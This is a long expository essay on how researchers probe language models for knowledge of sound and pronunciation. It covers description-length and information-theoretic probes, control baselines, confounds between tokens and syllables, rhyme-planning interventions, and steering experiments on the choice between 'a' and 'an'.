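A probe can score higher on random labels than on real ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a larger probe on ELMo's embedding layer, and it scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. They proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its score.

Suppose Alice has the hidden states and the labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which the probe gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. The description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe, since Bob needs the same probe to decode the message.

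Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways. The variational code charges directly for the probe's weights. The online code avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any prediction, both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far. With K possible labels and S blocks, where block i ends at item tᵢ and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ items, the length is

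L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i+1 | their hidden states), for i = 1 to S − 1

Without a probe, it would take 320 bits to encode the labels for 320 word pairs, half of them rhymes. The table shows the probability that each of two hypothetical probes assigns to every correct label in a block.

| Pairs | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | no prediction | no prediction |
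| 21–40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 41–80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 81–160 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 161–320 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Description length | 119 bits | 162 bits |

Both probes end up equally good, but one needed far fewer examples. Its hidden states must have a simpler relation to rhyme.

In ELMo's embedding layer, the real tags took 163 kilobits with the variational code and the random tags took 267. Description length therefore reversed the misleading ranking that accuracy had given. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of them, and description length in none.

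A short description can reflect spelling rather than sound, though. If most rhymes in a test share their last letters, a probe can learn that pattern from a few examples, which is enough to make the description short.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for simple probes altogether. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R, meaning how much R reduces the uncertainty about T:

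I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state. H_q is the probe's average surprisal at the correct label, and it can't be lower than H(T | R), the true uncertainty that remains after seeing the hidden state. The difference H(T) − H_q is therefore a lower bound on the information the hidden states carry about the label. When half of the pairs rhyme, H(T) is 1 bit. A linear probe with an average surprisal of 0.7 bits shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.3 bits about rhyme, and a neural network that lowers the surprisal to 0.5 bits raises that bound to 0.5. The better probe gives a tighter estimate of the same quantity. On this view, the choice between saying that the hidden states encode the property and saying that the probe has learned the task is a false dichotomy.

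The argument is valid for mutual information, but Pimentel and colleagues point out that hidden states contain no more information about a label than the original text does, because processing a text cannot add information. Anyone who knows English can work out the pronunciation of "night" from its spelling. A sufficiently powerful probe could do the same from any vector that identifies the word, including one from an untrained network. Mutual information would then be equally high for a model that had learned about sound and one that had learned nothing.

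Pimentel and colleagues measure gain, which is the information in the hidden state minus the information in a control, a reduced version of that state such as the word's identity alone. For parts of speech, BERT's hidden states gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that gain and selectivity are equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe, and reports that the two agree closely in practice.

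Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, draw a different conclusion from the same result. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but is useless to someone without the key. They therefore measure what a limited kind of probe, such as a linear one, can extract. This suits phonology better, since the interesting question is whether a model has already derived sounds from letters.

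They also introduce a way to subtract what a baseline B already provides. One probe receives the baseline together with the hidden state h, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of h:

conditional score = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

In their study, B was the word's embedding. In the model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information that the embedding did not already supply lasted much longer. Liao and Shi's scores also decline in the later layers. If B were a list of a word's letters, the same calculation would show whether the models lose information about sound in those layers or only information about spelling.

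### Baselines that contain letters and length

The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommends control baselines, simple probes, results for all layers, and several random seeds and data splits. It also recommends distinguishing what a model encodes from what it uses. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect whether a model has seen test questions in training, requires both a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that one can build from superficial differences between the two sets of items. The classifier requirement fits rhyme tests well.

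Random vectors fall far short of that standard. Each of the following baselines gives a probe something that random vectors lack:

| Baseline | What the probe could use |
|---|---|
| Number of letters and tokens | Length |
| Letters and letter sequences | Spelling |
| Second word of a pair alone | Uneven choice of words |
| Untrained copy of the model | Recurring tokens and their positions |

None of these controls replaces the others. An untrained model gives the token "night" an arbitrary vector that contains nothing about its letters, so it cannot serve as a spelling baseline. A probe on an untrained model can still score well where tokens recur. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones, and a part-of-speech probe on the first layer still scored 95.7%, against 97.8% for the trained model. The description lengths differed more clearly, at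 273 kilobits for the random model and 209 for the trained one.

For regressions, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares errors instead of accuracies:

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / control's error)

That study's control is a probe trained on shuffled labels. Such a probe can do little better than guess the average, so with squared errors the formula gives roughly the ordinary R². The formula is more informative with a stronger control, such as a probe that receives only letters and length. The best syllable probe for Llama 3.1 had an R² of .713. If the letters-and-length probe reached .60 on the same words (an invented figure, since Liao and Shi did not run one), the probe on hidden states would have about 28% less squared error (1 − 0.287/0.40).

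### When tokens and syllables coincide

Liao and Shi's results for aligned words, which have as many tokens as syllables, are the strongest sign of such a confound. In BERT, the probe at the embedding layer receives only the position of the end marker, which reveals the token count and therefore the syllable count of these words. The syllable probe for aligned words reached an R² of .999 at that layer, while the pronunciation probe reached .004. For misaligned words, whose token counts predict syllable counts less well, the syllable probe reached .404.

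Liao and Shi do not comment on the .999, but their design suggests that the probe was counting tokens. It is hard to see what else the probe could have used, and most of the other models fit this explanation. GPT-Neo adds a position vector to every embedding, and its probe scored .945 for aligned words at the embedding layer. Mistral and the two Llamas bring in position only inside the layers, and their probes scored between .028 and .188 at the embedding layer and between .800 and .936 one fifth of the way up. GPT-2 is an exception. It adds position the same way as GPT-Neo, but its probe scored only .027 at the embedding layer before jumping to .980.

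In the aligned group, words with the same number of tokens also have the same number of syllables, so shuffling the syllable counts among them would leave every label unchanged. No statistical adjustment can separate the effects of token count and syllable count in this group, so the evaluator needs other words. One option is to use only words that the tokeniser keeps whole and to match them for number of letters. For example, "school" and "animal" both have six letters, but "school" has one syllable and "animal" has three.

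### What a low score on phoneme numbers means

Confounds can inflate a score, but the design of the pronunciation task can also hide information. Liao and Shi's probe predicts an arbitrary number for each phoneme. The numbering matters a great deal when the hidden states contain only partial information about the phonemes. It would not matter if they identified every phoneme perfectly in a linear way, since a weighted sum could then produce any set of numbers.

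A probe that could tell vowels from consonants, but not one vowel or one consonant from another, would do best by predicting the average number for the phoneme's class. If all 39 phonemes were equally common and the 15 vowels had the numbers 1 to 15, it would reach an R² of about .71. If the phonemes were instead numbered alphabetically, which mixes vowels and consonants, the same probe would reach about .18. A low R² may therefore mean that the hidden states contain little about pronunciation, or that the numbering gives similar sounds distant numbers.

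A negative result is weak evidence even when the probe has a separate output for each phoneme, as McLaughlin and colleagues' probe does. *Excess Separability* points out that such a result shows only that a linear probe could not recover the property at one place in the model. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) notes that control tasks test whether a positive result is trustworthy, but interpreting a negative one requires a separate calculation of whether the experiment could have detected the property.

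### Word endings in Italian and French

Goriely and Buttery provide the clearest example in phonology of a baseline that changes how a score should be interpreted. They trained linear probes on the last layer of their phoneme models to predict whether a phoneme was the last in its word. They used equal numbers of final and non-final phonemes, and no word appeared in both the training and the test data. Chance accuracy should have been 50%, as the earlier study whose method they used had assumed.

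They also probed untrained models, and the probe scored 51% for French and 68% for Italian. An untrained model still gives each phoneme its own recognisable vector, and 84% of the Italian words end in one of four vowels. A probe can therefore do well by labelling those vowels as final and everything else as non-final. If the same vowels made up 40% of the non-final positions, this rule would be right ½ (84% + 60%) = 72% of the time. French words end in a wider range of phonemes, so a similar rule gains almost nothing. Splitting the data by word does not prevent the probe from using this rule, because the phonemes in the test words also occur in the training words.

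Goriely and Buttery used normalised entropy to measure how evenly words' final phonemes are spread in each language. The value is 0 if every word ends in the same phoneme and 1 if all endings are equally common. Of the 31 languages, Italian had the lowest value (0.51) and French the highest (0.84). Across the languages, normalised entropy correlated at −0.69 with the untrained models' accuracy.

The untrained baseline sets a different chance level for each language. In both Italian and French, an accuracy of 75% would be 25 points above a coin toss, but it would be only 7 points above the untrained model in Italian and 24 in French. That is 22% of the possible improvement over the untrained model in Italian (7 of 32 points) and 49% in French (24 of 49). Goriely and Buttery's trained models were significantly more accurate than the untrained baseline in every language. The correlation with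 word endings weakened to −0.52 in the smallest trained models and was no longer significant in the two larger sets, so those probes must have used more than the identity of the last phoneme.

### Building a rhyme probe

An evaluator could apply these lessons to rhyme in the following way.

1. Collect equal numbers of rhymes with similar endings ("night" and "light"), rhymes with different endings ("night" and "kite"), non-rhymes with similar endings ("cough" and "tough") and non-rhymes with different endings ("night" and "cough"). Match the groups for length and number of tokens, and use each second word equally often in rhymes and non-rhymes.

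2. Split the data by word rather than by pair, so that no test word occurs in training. Related forms such as "night" and "midnight" belong on the same side. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists a similar split among the standard controls for linear probes, along with test pairs that separate a surface feature from the label.

3. Train the same kind of probe on the letters and lengths of both words, on the second word alone, and on the hidden states of an untrained copy of the model. Then add the model's hidden states to the letters and measure the improvement.

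4. Train one probe only on pairs in which spelling and sound agree, such as "night" and "light", and test it on pairs in which they disagree. A probe that relies on matching letters will call "cough" and "tough" a rhyme and reject "night" and "kite", so it will score close to zero. A score well above 50% would be strong evidence of information about sound. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the training pairs gave the probe no reason to prefer sound to spelling. The evaluator should therefore also train a probe on all four kinds of pair.

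5. Report the probe and the baselines at every layer, with several random seeds. Anyone who wants to single out the best layer should choose it on separate data, since the highest of many test scores is partly luck.

6. Use enough pairs to detect the difference that matters. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points with 80 test pairs and 2.5 points with 1,000. A small test could easily miss a five-point advantage over spelling.

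The same approach works for single phonemes. A probe for /b/ should give a low probability for "thumb" and "debt", which contain the letter but not the sound. A probe for /f/ should give a high probability for "phone", which contains the sound but not the letter. If the probes fail on such words but succeed on regularly spelled ones, they are probably detecting letters rather than sounds.

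## Whether the model uses the sound information it holds

A rhyme probe that passed all these checks would show that a model's hidden states contain information about sound, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore a property that a probe can read, as Barez and colleagues point out. To test for use, a researcher has to change the information inside the model and see whether the output changes as predicted. Such experiments have altered the rhymes that models produce and their choice between "a" and "an". In one study, the change that switched the article had little effect on the model's answers to a direct question about the sound.

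### Information without a function

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to predict whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for other linguistic properties. The models encoded properties that the task did not require, and much of this information came from their initial word embeddings. In artificial data, probes recovered a property well above chance even when the researchers had assigned it at random, so it could not help with the task.

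One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove that information and run the model without it. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers who did this in 2021 found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the property matters for the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some final-layer states that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing certain states changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them.

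Other interventions add or replace information. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to a hidden state while the model runs. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. Suppose that one prompt asks for rhymes with "clean", to which the model replies "keen", and the other asks for rhymes with "track", to which it replies "back". If D is the score of "keen" minus the score of "back", the usual measure of a patch from the first run into the second is

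effect = (D_patched − D_track) / (D_clean − D_track)

In an invented example, D is −4 for "track" and 6 for "clean". A patch that raises D from −4 to 0.8 has an effect of 4.8/10 = 0.48. A part of the model with an effect of 0 makes no difference to the choice, and one with an effect of 1 accounts for the whole difference between the prompts.

### Changing the vowel of a word

McLaughlin and colleagues used the phoneme directions from their embedding probe to change the sound of a word inside Llama 3.2 1B. The prompt introduced a list of words that rhyme with a given word. Before the first layer, they replaced the word's embedding E with

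E + c(μ − ξ)

where ξ is the direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for a different vowel, and c sets the strength of the change. For "leet", they subtracted the direction for /iː/ and added the one for /ɛ/, the vowel of "let". As c increased, the model's predictions moved from words with /iː/ to words with /ɛ/. The change was not always clean. When McLaughlin and colleagues moved "store" towards /ɛ/, words with /iː/ appeared at low strengths, and the same happened with other words that have the vowel of "store".

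The model therefore uses something in the embedding that correlates with the vowel. This may partly be spelling, because "leet" and "let" differ in their letters as well as their sounds. If the altered "leet" produced "sweat" and "debt" as readily as "bet", spelling would be an unlikely explanation. McLaughlin and colleagues show individual examples but do not report a success rate or count how the new rhymes are spelled.

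McLaughlin and colleagues then used activation patching to find which parts of the model carry the information. Most of the candidates were attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Head 13 in layer 12 had an effect of 0.48, while the next highest effect was 0.19 and the average was 0.002. Just before the model names a rhyme, this head attends to the word to be rhymed. They call it a "phoneme mover head".

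To see what the head contributes, they converted its output into scores for vocabulary tokens. For "plush", the highest-scoring tokens included an Arabic one for the sound "sh", and for "clean", a Hindi one pronounced "een". Shared Latin letters cannot explain these matches, so they are better evidence than the vowel swap that the head carries sound information. However, the model could have learned the matches from names and loanwords written in both scripts.

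McLaughlin and colleagues also inspected 100 runs by hand. They called the head's output coherent if at least five of its ten highest-scoring tokens sounded like the rhyme, and they counted a run as successful if a correct rhyme was among the model's ten most probable next tokens. The published percentages add up to 98:

| | Coherent output | Incoherent output |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 55% | 0% |
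| Failure | 25% | 18% |

In 25 of the 43 failures, the head had passed on suitable information about sound, but the model still did not rank a correct rhyme among its top ten. A prompted test would count all 43 as failures of phonology. The judgments are rather loose, but the 25 cases are a direct example of the gap that critics of prompted tests suspect between the information a model holds and the information it uses.

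The model can rhyme without this head. Two heads in layer 14 attend to the same words, and rhyming got worse only when the researchers disabled all three. The model then usually gave a single letter followed by a second token, such as "l" and "ush", with mixed results. An evaluator who disabled only the most important head would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use it.

### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

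In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme early and writes towards it, rather than waiting until the end of the line to look for one. They used a transcoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal states into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the main experiment. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", which changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

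The rest of the line changed as well. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives the original line as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" and the line with "rabbit" suppressed as "His hunger was a powerful habit". These experiments show that the model used a plan for a particular word. They are less direct evidence about sound, because "green" does not rhyme with "grab it" and the intervention overrode the rhyme.

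Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, toward a different rhyme. They collected first lines ending in words from ten rhyme families, such as "-ight". For each pair of families, they calculated the difference between the average hidden states at the end of the lines, then added 1.5 times that difference at a single token. Most models then rhymed with the new family about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. The researchers also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and let the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word from the intended family more often than chance, so the words leading up to the rhyme had already made that ending more likely.

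In one version of Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect. Copying only their steered outputs into an unsteered run recovered between 59% and 93% of that effect in four couplets. Like the head in Llama, they attend to the end of the first line. Words in a rhyme family also tend to be spelled similarly, so this method alone cannot separate sound from spelling.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models use the sound information they hold. Hanna and Ameisen examined transcoder features in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. The tokens that activate these features most are often word fragments that spell the same sound differently. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the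 rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a rhyming rate of about 60% for the 14-billion-parameter model without intervention. But the words before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so these models seem to carry the rhyme forward without doing much to prepare for it.

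Small models may not use the line break at all. Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Features for a rhyme word had an effect only next to the point where the model had to produce that word. He then replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as limiting the Haiku finding, not refuting it. It also fits the results of Maar and colleagues, who could steer every model at the last word of the first line but only a few at the line break. A small model can look back at the last word of the first line when it produces the rhyme, which still requires information about how that word sounds.

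The finding extends to a much stronger model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6 with two auxiliary models, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that turns the description back into a hidden state. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered the model with the difference between the hidden states produced from the two descriptions. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit succeeded only about half the time. The steering is stronger evidence than the description, because they warn that such descriptions include invented details. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports a system that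 reconstructed hidden states almost as well as others while 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

### A direction for "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" allows a cleaner test, because the first letter of some English words suggests the wrong article. Kim and Lee used such words to study Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B. They searched up to 500,000 Wikipedia pages and kept lower-case tokens that followed "a" or "an" at least 30 times and the same one at least 95% of the time. They labelled tokens that mostly followed "an" as vowel-initial and those that mostly followed "a" as consonant-initial.

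They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of words whose first letter agrees with the label, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". A classifier that always answered "consonant" would get about 71% of the exceptions right.

| | Training words | Exceptions correct | Accuracy on training words after removal | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
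| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,934 | 41 of 41 | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8,915 | 39 of 41 | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9,873 | 49 of 50 | 51.7% | 56.9% |

The only errors were "heir" and "honors" in Qwen and the fragment "hei" in Gemma. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction d in the embedding space, and a word's position along d indicates which article it takes.

The last two columns come from a test of whether the embeddings contain the distinction anywhere else. Kim and Lee removed the direction from every embedding,

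E′ = E − (E · d) d

and trained a new classifier on what was left. On words held out from the training set, accuracy fell from over 99.8% to below the level that classifiers reached with shuffled labels. A small neural network also did no better than chance on the exceptions. Kim and Lee conclude that the embeddings hold the distinction in a single dimension.

The collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. If a researcher removes the direction that connects the averages of two groups, the averages coincide, and no linear classifier can separate the groups better than a constant guess, however many differences there were before. Kim and Lee's direction comes from a classifier and not from the averages, but the two directions may be close. This would also explain why accuracy fell below chance, because when two averages match over a whole set of words, any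 gap between them in four fifths of the words must be reversed in the remaining fifth. The neural network is better evidence, since this argument covers only linear classifiers. Kim and Lee also tested only what a classifier could recover after the removal, and they do not report whether a model that had lost the direction would begin to write "a apple".

### Invented words without a spelling

To find out whether the models use the direction, Kim and Lee adapted the wug test. In the original, from 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko asked children for the plural of invented words such as "wug", which they could not have memorised. Kim and Lee's invented words have no letters at all. Each is an embedding drawn at random from a distribution with the same average and spread as real words. They took out its component along d and put back a chosen amount:

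z(α) = z − (z · d) d + α d

They made 500 such tokens for each model and gave each token 30 values of α, ranging from beyond the average for consonant-initial words to beyond the average for vowel-initial words. The tokens were as far from the centre of the embedding space as real words are, but not close to any particular word.

The model received a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", with the invented token as the noun, and had to continue an English translation that began "I saw". Chinese has no articles, so the sentence did not indicate which form to use. The model used "a" before nearly all the tokens when α was at the consonant average, and "an" before most of them when α was at the vowel average. Kim and Lee attribute the weaker preference for "an" to "a" being far more common in English.

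The versions of a token differed only in their position along d, and no model had encountered the token with an article, so memorized phrases cannot explain the switch. The experiment did not test how a model would treat an invented word that it had to read letter by letter, because it supplied the relevant information directly.

### Choosing an article before the noun

A model that writes from left to right must choose the article before it produces the noun. Kim and Lee suggested that it predicts the noun first. To test this, they trained a linear map from the hidden state just before the article to the final hidden state one token later, which the model uses to predict the word after the article. In the last layers, the map's five most probable words included the word that actually followed the article in about 90% of cases, well above the rate for randomly chosen positions in the text.

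They then used the map in reverse to convert d into a direction at the earlier position, and set the hidden state's value along that direction to the average for the other article. At the best layer, this switched the preferred article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. When Kim and Lee repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the forecast was right in 81.8% of cases, compared with 45.1% for random positions, and steering switched the article in 86.1%.

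These figures come from favourable examples. Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's first choice was right for both the article and the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models always continued with "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

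The high switching rates may also have a simpler cause. Just before the article, "the next noun starts with a vowel" and "the next token is *an*" are almost the same prediction, so a direction that represents the first may raise the score of "an" directly, without any step from the noun's sound to the article. The switches occurred in late layers, where such a direct effect would be strongest. Hanna and Ameisen tested for a direct effect in their own study. When they boosted features for "accountant", the models chose "an" more often, but the effect was much weaker with all other features held fixed. The features must therefore work largely through intermediate steps. Kim and Lee report no such test, and they acknowledge that they have not identified the computation that leads from the forecast to the article.

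Maar and colleagues found independent evidence for the forecast. Before each of their 23 models began answering a question, they steered its answer from a noun like "eye" to one like "heart", which also made "an" less frequent and "a" more frequent.

A large effect can also mislead because patching can open a path that the model does not normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. Suppose that one number in a hidden state differs between two inputs but has no effect on the output, while another is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. If the numbers are (1, 0) for one input and (0, 0) for the other, patching the first state into the second along a direction that weights both numbers equally produces (0.5, 0.5). The output then changes because the second number is 0.5, a value that neither input would produce.

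A direction's effect also depends on how researchers find it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a direction trained to maximize its effect often changes the output more than copying the entire hidden state does. Kim and Lee fitted d to labels rather than to its effect on the output, which makes this kind of exaggeration less likely. Copying the whole hidden state before the article from one sentence to another would still be a useful comparison for their 84% to 90%.

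### Four other languages

Kim and Lee repeated the invented-token test in four more languages, using a different model for each. The Korean object particle has one form after a consonant and another after a vowel. The Turkish ending for "in" or "at" follows vowel harmony, as in *evde* ("at home") and *okulda* ("at school"). Italian has *un libro* ("a book") but *uno studente* ("a student"), and French shortens *le* and *la* to *l'* before most vowel sounds. In every language, moving the tokens along a direction learned from Wikipedia shifted the model's choice to the corresponding form.

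In French and Italian, where the article comes before the noun, the models also predict the noun. Steering switched the form in 74.9% of French cases and 66.3% of Italian ones. In Korean and Turkish, the form depends on the end of the preceding word, so the models don't need to predict a later word. The result in these two languages shows that the embeddings can carry information about the ends of words as well as their beginnings. But Kim and Lee did not set aside spelling exceptions in these languages as they had in English. Turkish and Korean spelling represents the relevant sounds quite directly, so these directions could represent letters rather than sounds.

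### The same tokens and a direct question

The last experiment is the most relevant to the dispute over prompted tests. Kim and Lee used the same 500 invented tokens and range of α, but replaced the translation with a question. They gave the model "the" followed by the token and asked whether the noun begins with a vowel sound in English pronunciation or, in a second version, a consonant sound. They measured the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no".

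If the models used d to answer, the probability of "yes" should have risen steadily with α for the vowel question and fallen for the consonant question. But the changes were much smaller than for the article and did not consistently go in the expected direction. Kim and Lee conclude that the information the models use to choose an article is not reliably available when someone asks them about the sound.

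This result is what critics of prompted tests would predict. An evaluator who saw only the answers might conclude that the models cannot tell a vowel-initial word from a consonant-initial one, although the same difference in the embedding determines whether they write "a" or "an". The result is stronger evidence than a good probe score next to a bad prompted score, because the researchers changed one thing and measured its effect on both kinds of output. Still, there are three reasons to doubt that the models have knowledge about sound that the question fails to elicit.

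### Does the direction stand for sound?

Kim and Lee's labels record which article a word follows, not how people pronounce it. The exceptions rule out the first letter as an explanation, but they cannot distinguish "begins with a vowel sound" from "takes *an*". A model could learn which words take *an* without connecting them with the phrase "vowel sound". In that case, the models would have no phonological knowledge that the question fails to detect.

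Neither the invented tokens nor the other languages settle this. Kim and Lee placed the tokens along a direction they had derived from articles, and their labels in the other languages also came from neighbouring words. They acknowledge that their labels may be imperfect stand-ins for sound. McLaughlin and colleagues' vowel swap is more helpful, because their labels came from Wiktionary transcriptions and the swap changed rhymes, which have nothing to do with articles. But they did not control for spelling, and they changed vowels within words, whereas the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word.

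A test could combine the strengths of both studies by taking labels from a pronouncing dictionary and training a direction only on words that seldom follow an article, such as "eats" and "brings". If that direction also sorted "hour" and "university" correctly and switched the article the model used before invented tokens, "takes *an*" would be a poor description of it.

French offers another test because some of its words take a form of the article that their sound would not predict. *Homme* ("man") and *héros* ("hero") both begin with a vowel sound because the "h" is silent, but French uses *l'homme* and *le héros*. If the evaluator left such words out of the training data, a direction for sound should put them on the same side, and a direction for the article should separate them.

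### Could the answer come from somewhere else?

Even if d represents sound, a model may use other information to answer questions about pronunciation. For "hour", it can draw on what it has learned about the word's spelling, or on dictionary entries that give its pronunciation. An invented token has neither, so a model that answered perfectly for every real word could still answer erratically for these tokens. In that case, Kim and Lee's result would show only that the model does not work out the sound of a noun from d alone.

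Other findings make a separate route plausible. Liao and Shi's probes recovered much more about syllables and pronunciation from the middle layers of Llama and Mistral than from the embeddings, so later layers seem to supply information that the embeddings do not express in a simple form. Kim and Lee's removal test is not evidence against this, because it checked the embeddings for a second trace of the distinction, while a later layer needs only the word's identity to retrieve its pronunciation.

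The last doubt is about the size of the models, which have one to three billion parameters. In the grammar studies, models of that size often failed when asked yes-or-no questions, regardless of what their probabilities showed. Kim and Lee do not report how often their models answer correctly for real words like "apple" and "banana". If the models cannot answer correctly even for those, the simple explanation for the flat result on invented tokens is that they cannot answer this kind of question at all. The 70-billion-parameter model would have been better for this test, but Kim and Lee repeated only the forecast and the steering on it.

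A more decisive experiment would start with real words. The evaluator would select words, including exceptions such as "hour" and "university", for which a large model chooses the right article and correctly answers the question about the first sound. The evaluator would then move each word's embedding along d to the opposite side and test both again. If the article changed but the answer stayed correct, the two abilities would depend on different information, and neither could serve as a test of the other. If both changed, the model would use the same information for both, and the flat result for invented tokens would reflect the tokens' lack of a spelling or the weakness of small models.

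The evaluator would also need to show that some intervention can change the answer, since otherwise a stable answer might mean only that the change was too weak. Patching the hidden states of "university" into a question about "hour", layer by layer, would show where the information behind the answer lies. Steering along any direction found there while the model translates "I saw a ..." would then test whether that direction also affects the translation.

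## Which measurement shows what a model knows

In Kim and Lee's experiment on small models, moving an invented noun along one direction in the embedding space switched the article that the models put before it, but had little effect on their answers about its first sound. Suppose that a large model behaved the same way with real words. It would write "an hour" and "a university", change the article when a researcher altered the information about the first sound, and answer at chance when asked whether "hour" begins with a vowel sound. Two researchers could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the model knows how "hour" begins, because they disagree about how much a wrong answer proves or about what counts as knowing.

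### What follows from a wrong answer

To answer a question about sound correctly, other than by luck, a model must contain the relevant information, retrieve it in response to the question, and report it in the requested form. A wrong answer shows that at least one of these conditions failed, but not which one, so it doesn't establish that the model lacks the information. Hu and Levy made this point about grammar.

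Evidence can be inconclusive and still count for something. Suppose that an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to know the sound of a word, and asks it for a rhyme. If the model knows the sound, it has a 0.4 chance of failing anyway, because of trouble with retrieval or reporting. If it doesn't know, it has a 0.95 chance of failing. By Bayes' rule, after one failure

P(knows | failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

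The wrong answer substantially lowers the probability that the model has the knowledge, from 0.5 to 0.30. A correct answer would have raised it to 0.92, so success would have been more informative than failure.

These figures depend on how the two failure rates compare. On a yes-or-no question, a model that knows nothing fails only half the time by guessing, so one failure would lower the probability only to 0.44. One failure on a very hard task also changes the probability little. If models that know the sounds of words fail 90% of the time to count the syllables in a long sentence, one failure leaves the probability at 0.49.

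Asking similar questions again may add little evidence, because the same obstacle can cause every failure. The model may not connect the word "rhyme" with what it has learned about endings, or it may tend to repeat the word in the question. Five independent failures would reduce the probability that the model knows the sound from 0.5 to about 0.01, but failures on similar prompts are seldom independent. Suppose a model that knows the sound has a 0.3 chance of having an obstacle that makes it fail every question of this type, and otherwise fails one question in seven at random. Its chance of failing a single question is still 0.4 (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7), but its chance of failing five in a row is about 0.30 instead of 0.01. After five failures, the probability that the model knows the sound is 0.28, barely lower than after one.

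Rewording the question may leave such an obstacle in place. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions in two wordings, one close to the source text and one more natural, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. The similar scores give little reason to count a reworded question as a new test, though they don't prove that the models failed on the same facts both times.

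### Competence and performance

Linguists have a similar problem with people. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is their knowledge of the language, from their performance, which is how they use it on a given occasion. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim".

Hu and Levy suggest that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, competence is the information in the probabilities of isolated sentences and performance is what the model does when prompted. This view is plausible for the imagined model, which assigns "an hour" a higher probability than "a hour" and so has the competence and fails only to report it.

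The suggestion works badly for models that do better when asked. On grammar, the performance of the chat version of Gemma 4 31B would exceed its competence by 29 points. In a person, luck or a shortcut might explain such a gap, but neither is likely here. Both measurements also use the same network's probabilities after different text, such as "yes" after a question or "hour" after "an", so it is hard to see why only one kind of text should reveal what the model really knows.

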